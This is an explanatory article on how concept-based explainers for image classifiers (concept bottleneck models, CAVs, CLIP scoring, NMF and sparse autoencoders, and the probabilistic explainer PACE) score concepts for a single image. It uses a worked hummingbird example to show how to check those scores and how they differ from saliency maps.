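# Explaining a Single Image by Concepts: How Vision Explainers Score Concepts, How the Scores Are Checked, and How They Compare with Saliency Maps

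## What does it mean to explain one image by concepts?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a vision model's prediction using visual properties that recur across images, such as "red throat" or "striped wing". The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. The explanation for why it assigned a photograph to a species is a short list of concepts, each with a number. What the number means depends on the method, and it is easy to misread.

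In a hypothetical photograph, a hummingbird hovers at a flower in front of a pond, with its red throat facing the camera and its bill hidden by the petals. A classifier correctly labels the image "hummingbird". An explainer, a program that explains classifiers, gives high scores to three concepts: "water", "red throat" and "long bill". The red throat is visible and decides the class, but the pond has no effect on the class, and the bill isn't visible at all.

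### From pixels to a prediction

Between the pixels and the output, a neural network computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers, its activations. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any positive or negative value. The softmax function turns logits into predicted probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the classifier has only three classes and produces logits of 4.25 for "hummingbird", 2 for "warbler" and 1 for "finch". The probability of "hummingbird" is then about 87%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change any of them.

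*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a widely used kind of classifier. In a typical configuration, it cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of square patches and turns each of the 196 patches into a vector of 768 numbers. It adds information about each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Twelve layers then update all these vectors together, and a classification head computes the logits from the final state of the class token.

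Dosovitskiy and colleagues use the term "patch embedding" for a patch's vector as it enters the network. Wang, Tan and Wang (2024), who explain vision transformers in *Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers*, use it for the vector that the transformer has computed for that patch using the patch's context. This is the usual sense in work on explanation. The difference matters because, by the later layers, the vector at the flower's position can contain information about the bird's throat.

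The vectors exchange information through attention. For each pair of vectors, a layer measures how well a "query" computed from one matches a "key" computed from the other. A softmax turns these matches into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and each vector's update is a weighted sum of all the vectors' contents, including its own. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Wang and colleagues' explainer takes the final layer's attention weights from the class token to the 196 patches and averages them over the heads to decide how heavily each patch should count. But a large attention weight does not establish that the prediction depended on the patch. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) explains that the layers mix information progressively, so attention weights alone are not a reliable guide to what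 each patch contributed.

### What counts as a concept

Researchers have not settled on one definition of a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) says a precise definition is hard to give and instead lists three desired properties. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, they should look alike, and the concept should be important, meaning that it must be present for the class to be predicted correctly. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, define a concept as a notion that people can describe in words. It might be a property of the scene ("sunny"), an object, a part ("beak"), or a material, texture or color.

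It is more useful to define a concept as a visual property or part that recurs across images and corresponds to something identifiable in the model's activations, without requiring it to be important. If importance were required, "water" would not be a concept for the hummingbird class, and no explainer could report that a pond was in the picture but made no difference.

Lee and colleagues describe several ways a network can represent a concept. The simplest is a single unit, whose activation serves as the score. One unit is often not enough, because networks tend to spread information over many units. A concept can also be a direction in the space of activations, so that an image scores high when its activation vector points that way, or a cluster, so that the score depends on how close the vector is to the cluster's center. An explainer can score an image only on the concepts in its vocabulary,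 a fixed set of K concepts that people wrote down in advance or an algorithm extracted from the activations of many images.

The main alternative to concepts is the saliency map, a heatmap that scores each pixel or region by its influence on the prediction. On the hummingbird photograph, it might highlight the throat, but it would not show whether the color, shape or sheen of the feathers mattered. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such methods as showing where the important features are but not which concepts the model uses.

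### Presence, contribution and location

A concept score can mean that the concept is in the picture (presence), that it raised or lowered the output for a class (contribution), or that it appears in a particular place (location). *Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between what, how much and where, but it mixes the first two a little. Its method selects a concept when at least one patch of the image matches it strongly enough, which is a test of presence, yet the paper describes the selected concepts as the ones that influence the prediction. A pond could pass that test without affecting the prediction, and the method's separate importance score would be needed to show this.

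*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) named a type of classifier, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), that has two parts. The first part predicts concept scores from the image, and the second computes the class from those scores alone. In the simplest case, the second part multiplies each score by a fixed weight for the class and adds up the products.

| Concept | Visible in the photograph? | Concept score | Weight for "hummingbird" | Contribution to the logit |
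|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Red throat | Yes | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Long bill | No | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 |

The contributions add up to the logit of 4.25. "Water" ranks first by score but last by contribution. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) warn in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that ranking concepts by value alone is misleading, because the class weights can greatly enlarge or shrink a concept's effect. *SketchXplain* (2026) therefore keeps two numbers per concept, one for whether it is present and one for how much it matters to the class.

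A concept's contribution also depends on which output is measured. If the score for "red throat" is set to zero and the logits of the other two classes are held fixed, the probability of "hummingbird" falls from 87% to 22% and the prediction changes to "warbler". If the score for "long bill" is set to zero instead, the probability falls to 71% and the prediction stays the same. A concept that raised all three logits by the same amount would contribute to each logit but not to any probability. In more complex models, the named concepts may not account for the whole logit. *Why Fake?* (2026), which explains detectors of manipulated faces, therefore splits the logit into the concepts' contributions and a residual that no concept explains.

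A concept's absence can also affect a prediction, even when the model makes no mistake. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call it an encoded absence if a unit in the network has a higher activation when a concept is missing than when it is present. Their example is a classifier that recognizes an Irish setter partly by the lack of a snout typical of other breeds. If the bird classifier had a fourth concept, "yellow breast", with a weight of −3 for "hummingbird" and a score of 0 on this photograph, its contribution in the table would be 0 × −3 = 0. Yet a fully yellow breast would have cut the "hummingbird" logit to 1.25 and made "warbler" the prediction. Methods that credit only what is in the image miss this evidence. Hesse and colleagues look for it by computing the attributions for a class on images of other classes.

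A concept map, a heatmap for a single concept, can show where the explainer detected the concept or where the concept affected the class. *Why Fake?* shows both kinds side by side. For "water", a good detection map covers the pond, while a good effect map is blank. This photograph has no correct location for "long bill", though a map may still highlight some area, perhaps around the head.

An error in a concept's location can distort its measured contribution. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept's representation, location and contribution as separate goals, but it measures contribution by blanking out the region where the concept map is brighter than its own average and recording the drop in probability. If the map for "long bill" covered the throat, the blanking would remove the red feathers, and the resulting drop would be attributed to the bill.

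### One image or a whole class

The three contributions in the table concern one photograph, so the explanation is local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across a class or a dataset. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes global explanations as identifying trends representative of the model's behavior in general.

The bottleneck example includes both a global and a local value. The weight of 4.0 for "red throat" is global because it is the same for every photograph, while the contribution of 3.2 is local. If a second photograph showed a hummingbird from behind, with a score of 0.05 for "red throat", the contribution would shrink to 0.2 while the weight stayed at 4.0. Explaining that photograph by the red throat would describe the class rather than the photograph.

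Where a model has no such weights, researchers can calculate a concept's global attribution from its local ones. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) hide a concept in an image and take the drop in the predicted probability as the concept's local attribution. For example, they cover the mouth in a smiling face and measure how far the probability of "male" falls. The global attribution starts from the average drop over the 50 images that best match the concept. But if a concept raises the probability by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the average is zero even though the concept mattered in every image.

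### Two standards of correctness

An explanation of the hummingbird photograph can be correct in two senses. It can be correct about the image, meaning that the concepts it reports as present are visible there. A person can check this by looking at the picture, at least when the picture is clear. The explanation can also be correct about the model's computation, meaning that the concepts it credits with an effect did have that effect. Researchers call this faithfulness, and checking it requires knowing how the model works or running an experiment on it.

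*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper from research on language models, contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility should not be used in place of agreement with the image. "Long bill" is a convincing reason for the class because hummingbirds have long bills, but it is false of this photograph. Plausibility is also not very useful for judging faithfulness. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that a model may work in a way no person would, in which case a faithful explanation of it gets an unfairly low mark for plausibility.

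An explanation is faithful in a weak sense if its concept scores carry information about the model's prediction, and in a stronger sense if the model used those concepts to make the prediction. Wang and colleagues measure the weaker sense by training a simple classifier to recover a vision transformer's predicted label from the concept scores. They rate an explanation as more faithful the more often the classifier succeeds. The classifier can succeed even when the transformer didn't use the concepts. For example, if most hummingbird photographs happened to include a pond, the "water" score would help the classifier recover the label even if the transformer ignored ponds.

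The two standards can conflict over a single concept. In the bottleneck example, the classifier computes the class only from the concept scores, so the mistaken 0.7 for "long bill" adds 1.05 to the logit. An explanation that lists "long bill" is therefore right about the model, although it is wrong about the picture. Leaving the concept out would fit the picture but misreport the computation, so the explanation that lists it is better for someone trying to find out why a classifier fails. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) shows a photograph of a lagoon that its model classified as a natural lake, with "canoeing" as the top detected concept, although the picture shows no canoeing. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, call such errors concept hallucination, in which the model infers a concept from its context although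 the concept itself is missing.

If the explainer works from outside the classifier, the high score for "long bill" may not correspond to anything the classifier computes. In that case the explanation is wrong by both standards, but its list of concepts would look the same as a correct one.

Even "right about the model" needs a qualification, because a concept's name may not match what its score measures. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a study of the standard bird dataset for CBMs. The usual training labels are the same for every image of a species, so a photograph in which the bill is hidden still has the species' typical bill label. A model can fit these labels by recognizing the species from other cues and reporting the concepts that go with it. Its "long bill" score would then measure evidence that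 the bird is a hummingbird, and the part of the model that computes the class would have learned to use the score that way.

This affects what people can do with the explanation. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one attraction of CBMs as letting a user replace a mispredicted concept with its true value so that the model can recompute the class. For the hummingbird, a user who sees no bill would change 0.7 to 0. This would make the description of the picture more accurate but lower the probability of the correct class from 87% to 71%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that when a score tracks the species, the effect of such a correction no longer reflects the person's judgment about the bill. They tested a precondition for useful corrections, that the evidence a person would inspect drives the concept scores, and found that it often failed in the models they audited.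 They did not test corrections directly.

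## Which concepts can an image be scored on, and what do the scores mean?

The scores for the hummingbird photograph were all between 0 and 1 because the classifier was a CBM. Two other explainers might score "red throat" at 14.2 and 0.27 on the same photograph, and both could be high scores for their methods. The scale and meaning of a score depend on how people chose the concepts or how an algorithm extracted them.

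### Concepts that people choose

People can define a concept by collecting examples of it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction learned from such examples. For "striped", a user collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images per concept, found with a search engine.

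If v is the CAV and a is the activation vector of a new image, the concept score is the projection of a on v:

s = v · a

The projection can take any value, and it grows with both the length of a and how closely a points along v. To sort images by a concept, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues instead use the cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the lengths of both vectors so that it always lies between −1 and 1.

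A CAV captures whatever sets the examples apart from the random images, which may not be the concept the user intended. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example CEOs wore suits. Even a meaningless set of images produces a CAV, so the researchers retrain each CAV, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep the concept only if its measured effect on the class is consistent across the runs.

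The linear classifier behind a CAV can also output a probability, but this is the probability that an image belongs to the example set rather than the random set. Suppose the classifier was trained on equal numbers of striped and random photographs and gives a new photograph a probability of 0.9. If 1% of the photographs it is later used on are striped, the probability that this one is striped is about 8%, even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated on its training data.

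A CBM learns its concepts from labels. For each concept k in the vocabulary, it computes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

p_k = σ(w_k · a + b_k), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The weights w_k and the constant b_k come from training on images labeled 1 for each concept present and 0 for each concept absent. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) interprets such sigmoid outputs as each concept's probability of being active. More precisely, p_k estimates the probability that the concept's label is 1, so its meaning depends on how people labeled the images.

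The standard bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* set its concept labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows are annotated as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the original annotations of each photograph on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, or 84% when only annotations marked as certain are counted. The paper's models matched the majority labels on about 97% of pairs. Some of the disagreement is annotation error, since only one person annotated each photograph, but a model that reported only what is visible could not match the majority labels nearly that often. On this dataset, a score of 0.7 for "long bill" is best read as a 70% probability that the bird belongs to a species with that label.

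The class predictor may not use the probability that the explanation displays. *Concept Bottleneck Models* trains a CBM in three ways, and in two of them the class predictor receives the value before the sigmoid, w_k · a + b_k. Concepts with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 look equally certain to a reader, but in these two cases the class predictor receives 3.9 for the first and 6.2 for the second.

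Users can also define a concept by typing a phrase. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text, trained together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The score for a phrase t_k on an image x is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

s_k = cos(E_image(x), E_text(t_k))

Scoring concepts with CLIP requires no example images or labels, but the scores come from CLIP and not from the classifier that the user wants to explain. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes how the label-free CBM applies CLIP's scores to another network. A language model writes the list of concepts, and a new layer on top of the unchanged network learns to reproduce CLIP's similarities. The class predictor uses standardized versions of these scores, so a score of 2 means that the concept scored two standard deviations above its average. If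 the concept is rare, the image may still match it poorly. The scores also inherit CLIP's mistakes, including concept hallucinations.

### Concepts extracted from the activations

An algorithm can look for concepts without any examples, labels or phrases. It starts from a matrix A in which each row is the activation vector of one image, crop or patch, and approximates this matrix by a product of two others:

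A ≈ UW

W has K rows, one direction per concept. Each row of U holds the K scores of one image, crop or patch, so the method rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its score. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that several well-known methods solve this problem and differ only in the constraints they put on U and W. In K-means clustering, which *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* uses, each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so every image segment belongs to exactly one concept. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular and allows negative scores, which are hard to interpret as amounts of a concept.

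Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can only add to the activations and never cancel each other. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, build their explainer on it. They take the images that a classifier assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, because they want to understand the model and not the people who labeled the images. They cut crops from these images, compute the activations of every crop at one layer and factorize the resulting matrix. To score a new image with activation vector a, they keep W fixed and look for the non-negative scores u that rebuild a best:

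minimize ½‖a − uW‖² over all u ≥ 0

Suppose the activations have only three numbers and the vocabulary has two concepts, with directions (2, 1, 0) for "red throat" and (0, 1, 1) for "petal". An image with activations (4, 3, 1) then scores 2 for "red throat" and 1 for "petal", because 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 1). If the direction for "red throat" were half as long, (1, 0.5, 0), its score would be 4, and the score times the direction would still be (4, 2, 0). Comparing two concepts' scores therefore means little unless the method fixes the lengths of the directions.

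Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace the search for the best scores with a small neural network that computes them in one step. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, use the following form for each patch embedding a:

z = ReLU(W_enc a), â = W_dec z

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code z holds the concept scores, and â is the rebuilt version of a. Training reduces the difference between a and â while penalizing large codes, which pushes most scores to zero. Another common version, the TopK SAE, keeps only a fixed number of the largest scores. The dictionary is much larger than in NMF. Choi and Lim, for example, use a code 16 or 32 times as long as the patch embedding.

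This SAE scores each patch separately, and Choi and Lim average the patch scores to get one score for the image. The average depends on both how strongly a concept appears and how much of the image it fills. Suppose that, in an image of 196 patches, "red throat" scores 5 on 8 patches and "water" scores 1 on 98 patches, and both score 0 elsewhere. The averages are 0.20 for "red throat" and 0.50 for "water", so "water" ranks first. If the explainer used the highest patch score instead, "red throat" would rank first, with 5 against 1.

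An extracted concept has no name at first. Choi and Lim have GPT-4o, a language model, write a short description of each concept from the images that score highest on it. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with the phrase whose CLIP text vector is most similar to the concept's direction, then refines the choice using the relations between concepts. Both methods name the concept after it has been scored, so a wrong name doesn't change the score but misleads readers about what it means.

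### Which scores are probabilities

Only one of these methods gives each concept a probability directly.

| Source of the vocabulary | Score for one image | Range | Is it a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example images (CAV) | Projection on v, or cosine similarity | Any number, or −1 to 1 | No |
| Concept labels (CBM) | Sigmoid of a weighted sum | 0 to 1 | Yes, that the concept's label is 1 |
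| Phrases (CLIP) | Cosine similarity of image and text | −1 to 1 | No |
| NMF (CRAFT) | Non-negative coefficient u_k | 0 upward | No |
| SAE | Sparse code z_k | 0 upward, mostly 0 | No |

Any list of numbers can be turned into values that look like probabilities, but what they mean depends on the function used. Suppose an explainer gives three concepts raw scores of 2, 1 and −1. A sigmoid treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question. The softmax, which the classifier uses for its classes, makes the values sum to one, so raising one concept's score lowers the other concepts' values. The last column of the table shows the softmax values with an exact copy of the first concept added to the vocabulary.

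| Concept | Raw score | Sigmoid | Softmax | Softmax with the copy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red throat | 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Green back | 1 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Yellow breast | −1 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Copy of "red throat" | 2 | 0.88 | – | 0.41 |

Before the copy is added, the sigmoids sum to 1.88, which is fine because a bird can have both a red throat and a green back. Adding the copy doesn't change those sigmoids, but it lowers the softmax value of "red throat" from 0.71 to 0.41, even though the picture and the model are the same. The softmax values of the two copies sum to 0.83, not the original 0.71.

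Concepts often overlap, though exact copies are rare. Wittenmayer and colleagues look for pairs in which one concept is almost always active on a patch whenever the other is. In their example, the general concept "turtle" can have "leatherback turtle" as a special case and "turtle shell" as a part. A photograph of a leatherback turtle shows all three, so their sigmoid scores could all be close to 1. Softmax scores would have to share a fixed total, so a more detailed vocabulary would make each turtle concept look less important.

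A softmax also cannot show that none of the concepts is present, because it depends only on the differences between scores. If the raw scores were −3, −4 and −6 instead of 2, 1 and −1, the sigmoids would fall to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.002, but the softmax would still give "red throat" 0.71. Softmax values would be true probabilities of presence only if every image contained exactly one concept from the vocabulary.

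Softmax values also depend on the scale of the similarities. CLIP similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give softmax values of 51% and 49%, but multiplying both similarities by 100 first, as people often do with CLIP, gives 99.3% and 0.7%. Neither pair of percentages describes what is in the image more accurately.

For non-negative scores such as SAE codes, a simpler option is to divide each score by the total. Scores of 2 and 1 then become shares of 67% and 33%. These shares don't change if all scores double, but they depend on the lengths of the concept directions. In the NMF example, shortening the throat's direction to (1, 0.5, 0) would double its score and raise its share from 67% to 80%, even though the image is the same.

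A share of something countable is easier to interpret. If a method assigns each of the 196 patches to exactly one concept and 98 of them go to "water", the share of 0.5 means that half of the patches show water. PACE, the probabilistic explainer of Wang and colleagues, also builds its concept distribution from the patches of the image. But such a distribution describes how much of the image belongs to each concept, so a small but clearly visible red throat gets a small share.

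### Uncertainty about a score

A CBM's score of 0.5 for "long bill" could mean either that the bill is clearly visible but of medium length, or that a leaf covers it. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) address photographs in which part of the animal is out of view. Their version of the CBM, ProbCBM, also reports how uncertain each score is.

For each concept, ProbCBM predicts a normal distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. It also learns two fixed points per concept, z⁺ for "present" and z⁻ for "absent". To score an image, it draws several vectors z from the distribution, computes the following for each and averages the results:

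p(present | z) = σ(α(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here α is a positive number learned in training. The closer a vector is to z⁺ compared with z⁻, the higher the probability. The uncertainty is a separate measure of how widely the distribution spreads, the geometric mean of its variances. Two images can therefore both get a probability of 0.5 but have very different uncertainties. To stop the variances from shrinking to zero in training, Kim, Jung and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each distribution close to a standard normal.

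The evidence is mixed on whether this number tracks what a person would find unclear. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarizes the original results on CUB and AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. In those results, uncertainty rises when something hides the relevant part of the image, and higher uncertainty goes with lower accuracy. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows randomly chosen test images on which ProbCBM often assigns low uncertainty to concepts that are hard to see. That paper proposes a rival method, and it shows only a few examples, which it describes as limited in scope.

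For models with ordinary sigmoid scores, the same paper computes the uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. This adds no information to the score, because every concept with a probability of 0.7 gets an uncertainty of 0.21, whether the bill is blurred, hidden or in plain view.

Both approaches treat the concepts separately. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that a standard CBM assumes the concepts are independent given the image. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead models the scores jointly, so uncertainty about one concept can be linked to uncertainty about another. For example, if a blurred photograph leaves it unclear whether the bird is a hummingbird, the scores for "long bill" and "red throat" are likely to be wrong together.

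*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) proposes U-ACE, a method for classifiers that were not built around concepts. For each concept, U-ACE looks for a direction v in the classifier's activations a whose projections v · a track CLIP's similarity scores between images and the concept's phrase. Each concept score has a mean and an error interval. If the activations carry little information about a concept, no direction will match CLIP's scores well, and the interval should be wide. U-ACE uses these intervals when estimating how much each concept matters to the prediction.

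None of these methods produces a concept distribution, although all of them involve probability distributions. An uncertainty estimate concerns the possible values of one concept's score. A concept distribution θ is a set of K shares, one for each concept, that add up to one. If θ is 0.5 for "water", 0.25 for "bird" and 0.25 for "flower", the 0.5 means that half of the image is water, not that water has a 50% chance of being present. That estimate may be quite certain, and a flat distribution can describe a varied image rather than an uncertain estimate. Expressing uncertainty about θ would require an interval around each of its entries.

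### How the vocabulary limits the explanation

Some vocabularies are built for a single class. For the class "chain saw", Fel, Picard and colleagues found six concepts that seemed to be the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Such a list is short enough to read in full, but it can't be compared directly with another class's list, because each comes from a separate factorization. The third concept for "hummingbird" may have nothing in common with the third for "warbler".

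A class-specific vocabulary can also force an ill-fitting description onto an image. Fel, Picard and colleagues discuss a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a classifier labeled "shovel". CRAFT explained the label with the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in images of people shoveling snow or soil. The researchers conclude that the network mistook the astronaut's suit for ski pants. This may be right, but the vocabulary came from images that the classifier labels "shovel". If few of them show spacesuits, the factorization had no "spacesuit" concept and had to rebuild the activations from the concepts it did have. The leftover error ‖a − uW‖ would help distinguish these two possibilities, since a large error means that the vocabulary misses much of what the network computed.

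A shared vocabulary covers all classes. Choi and Lim train one SAE on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals, and score every image on the same concepts. Readers can then compare the "water" score of a hummingbird with that of a sea turtle. The drawback is that the vocabulary has thousands of entries.

People also have to choose K, the number of concepts. If K is too small, the method merges different properties into one concept, and if it is too large, it may split one property into several. CRAFT lets the user refine a concept that is hard to understand. It takes the 10% of crops that score highest for that concept and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet blended the parts. Wittenmayer and colleagues train their SAE to rebuild the activations from only the first few entries of the code, and also from progressively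 longer sets that begin with those entries. The early entries come to represent coarse concepts and the later ones finer concepts, so a single dictionary contains several levels of detail.

A larger dictionary does not necessarily include the directions a classifier relies on. Fel, Lubana and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a classifier's weight vector for each class and the closest concept direction. Enlarging a TopK SAE from 512 to 32,000 concepts left the average similarity at about 0.17 for ConvNeXt, an image classifier, but raised it from 0.13 to 0.29 for a vision transformer. A class may depend on several concepts together, so no single direction has to match its weights.

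Dictionaries also change from one training run to the next. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained dictionaries four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They paired each concept direction in one run with a direction in another to maximize the average cosine similarity. An average of 1 means both runs found the same concepts. The table gives their results for 2,000 concepts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and the share of the variation in the activations that each method reproduced.

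| Method | Agreement between runs | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| Standard SAE | 0.71 | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% |

The researchers take a value of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts recur in the next run and the other half are new. The average alone does not establish this, because it would also be about 0.5 if every concept had shifted moderately. In either case, the explanation of an image can depend on the run. For example, the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" in one SAE had no good counterpart in another run, where the closest direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

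Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, explain that this happens because many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations about equally well, so the training objective does not favor any one of them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues propose the relaxed archetypal SAE, which narrows the choice by requiring each concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations, apart from a small allowed deviation. This raised agreement between runs to the level of NMF, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

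A method could find the same wrong concepts on every run, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues also tested whether the methods recover known concepts. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, and gave each method as many concepts as there were objects. With DINOv2, the best-matching concept of a TopK SAE detected whether an object was present with an average accuracy of 81%, against 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because in a set of 20 equally common objects, each is missing from 80% of the collages, so always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time.

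Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a dictionary for ordinary photographs should contain. Rocchi and colleagues suggest a partial check using a CBM, which has learned a direction for each concept that people labeled. They test whether adding up a few SAE directions can reproduce each CBM direction. A failure would be a reason to doubt the dictionary, but the test covers only the concepts people thought to label.

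An SAE can also split a single visual concept across several dictionary entries. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that different entries often explain neighboring patches of the same region, so that the map for "grass", for example, has holes in the middle of a lawn. They trace this partly to the training objective, which adds up the errors and penalties of individual patches. Shuffling the patches of an image would leave the total unchanged, so the objective doesn't favor using one concept for a whole region over using several for scattered parts of it.

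An alternative, the Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which it estimates from the neighboring patches, and a local part for details such as edges. Training penalizes differences between the smooth parts of neighboring patches. On artificial data with known concepts, the Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than a standard SAE in 96% of comparisons on average.

Mencattini and colleagues also tested it on DINOv2 activations for ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with regions outlined and labeled by people. For each labeled class, they found the single SAE concept that detected it best and calculated that concept's F1 score as a percentage of the F1 score of a linear classifier trained on the labels. F1 combines how many of the class's patches are found with how many detections are correct. For TopK SAEs, the spatial version raised the percentage from 57.5 to 65.4. It also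 raised region coherence, which measures whether patches in the same region have more similar codes than equally distant patches in different regions, from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures improved for all four types of SAE in the study.

Despite this gain, the spatial SAE reproduced less of the variation in the activations than the standard SAE, by 11 percentage points for broad patterns and 37 points for fine detail. Even with the spatial version, the best single concept for a class was on average only about two-thirds as good as the classifier trained on labels, so fragmentation may be only part of the problem.

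Fragmentation changes the scores of a single image even when the SAE misses nothing. In the earlier example, "red throat" scored 5 on 8 of 196 patches, for an image-level average of 0.20. If the SAE splits the throat among four entries that cover two patches each, each entry averages 0.05. A foliage concept that scored 1 on 20 patches would average 0.10 and rank above all four.

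## How does a probabilistic explainer give an image a distribution over concepts?

PACE (Probabilistic Concept Explainers), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2024, describes a vision transformer's prediction with a concept distribution θ. It fits the transformer's patch embeddings with a statistical model that has the same structure as those used to find topics in large collections of text.

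### From topics in documents to concepts in images

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics. A news article might be 70% politics and 30% sports. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, so "senate" is common in the politics topic and rare in the sports topic. The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. The algorithm receives only word counts, with no topic labels, and infers the topics from which words tend to occur in the same documents.

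PACE treats an image as a mixture of concepts in the same way, with patches in the role of words. Words recur across documents, but a patch's embedding is a vector of 768 numbers that will probably never occur again exactly. PACE therefore represents each concept k as a Gaussian distribution, which can be pictured as a cloud of vectors centered on the mean μ_k. The covariance matrix Σ_k describes how far the cloud extends in each direction.

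| Topic model | PACE | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Gaussian distribution over patch embeddings | μ_k, Σ_k |
| Topic shares of a document | Concept shares of an image | θ |
| Topic of one word | Concept of one patch | z_j, with estimated probabilities φ_j |
| Number of times a word occurs | Attention times number of patches | J × a_j |

*Variational Language Concepts for Interpreting Foundation Language Models* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models such as BERT, using a method called VALC. In one example, VALC describes a pair of news sentences mainly by the concepts "politics" and "government", and links "Senate" to "politics" and "tax" to "government". Because VALC works on vectors that depend on context, the same word can belong to different concepts in different documents, as can the same patch in different images in PACE.

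### The generative story

Like other topic models, PACE starts from an imaginary recipe for producing the data. For each image, the recipe has five steps:

1. Draw the concept distribution θ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α.
2. For each patch j, draw one concept z_j, where concept k has probability θ_k.
3. Draw the patch embedding e_j from that concept's Gaussian, J × a_j times. J is the number of patches, and a_j is the class token's attention to patch j, averaged over the heads of the final layer.
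4. Draw the predicted label ŷ from a softmax whose inputs depend on the image's average concepts.
5. Compare the image with a perturbed copy, and draw a yes-or-no variable y_s for whether the two come from the same image.

The transformer doesn't produce embeddings or labels this way, but the generative process lets PACE work backward from the embeddings, attention weights and label to the θ and patch concepts that would make them likely.

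Each draw from a Dirichlet distribution is a list of K non-negative shares, one per concept, that sum to one. The distribution's parameters α are K positive numbers, also one per concept. If they are all well below 1, most draws put nearly all of the total on a few concepts. Wang and colleagues note in their work on VALC that making the shares sum to one forces the concepts to compete, and that the Dirichlet prior further favors explanations with few concepts.

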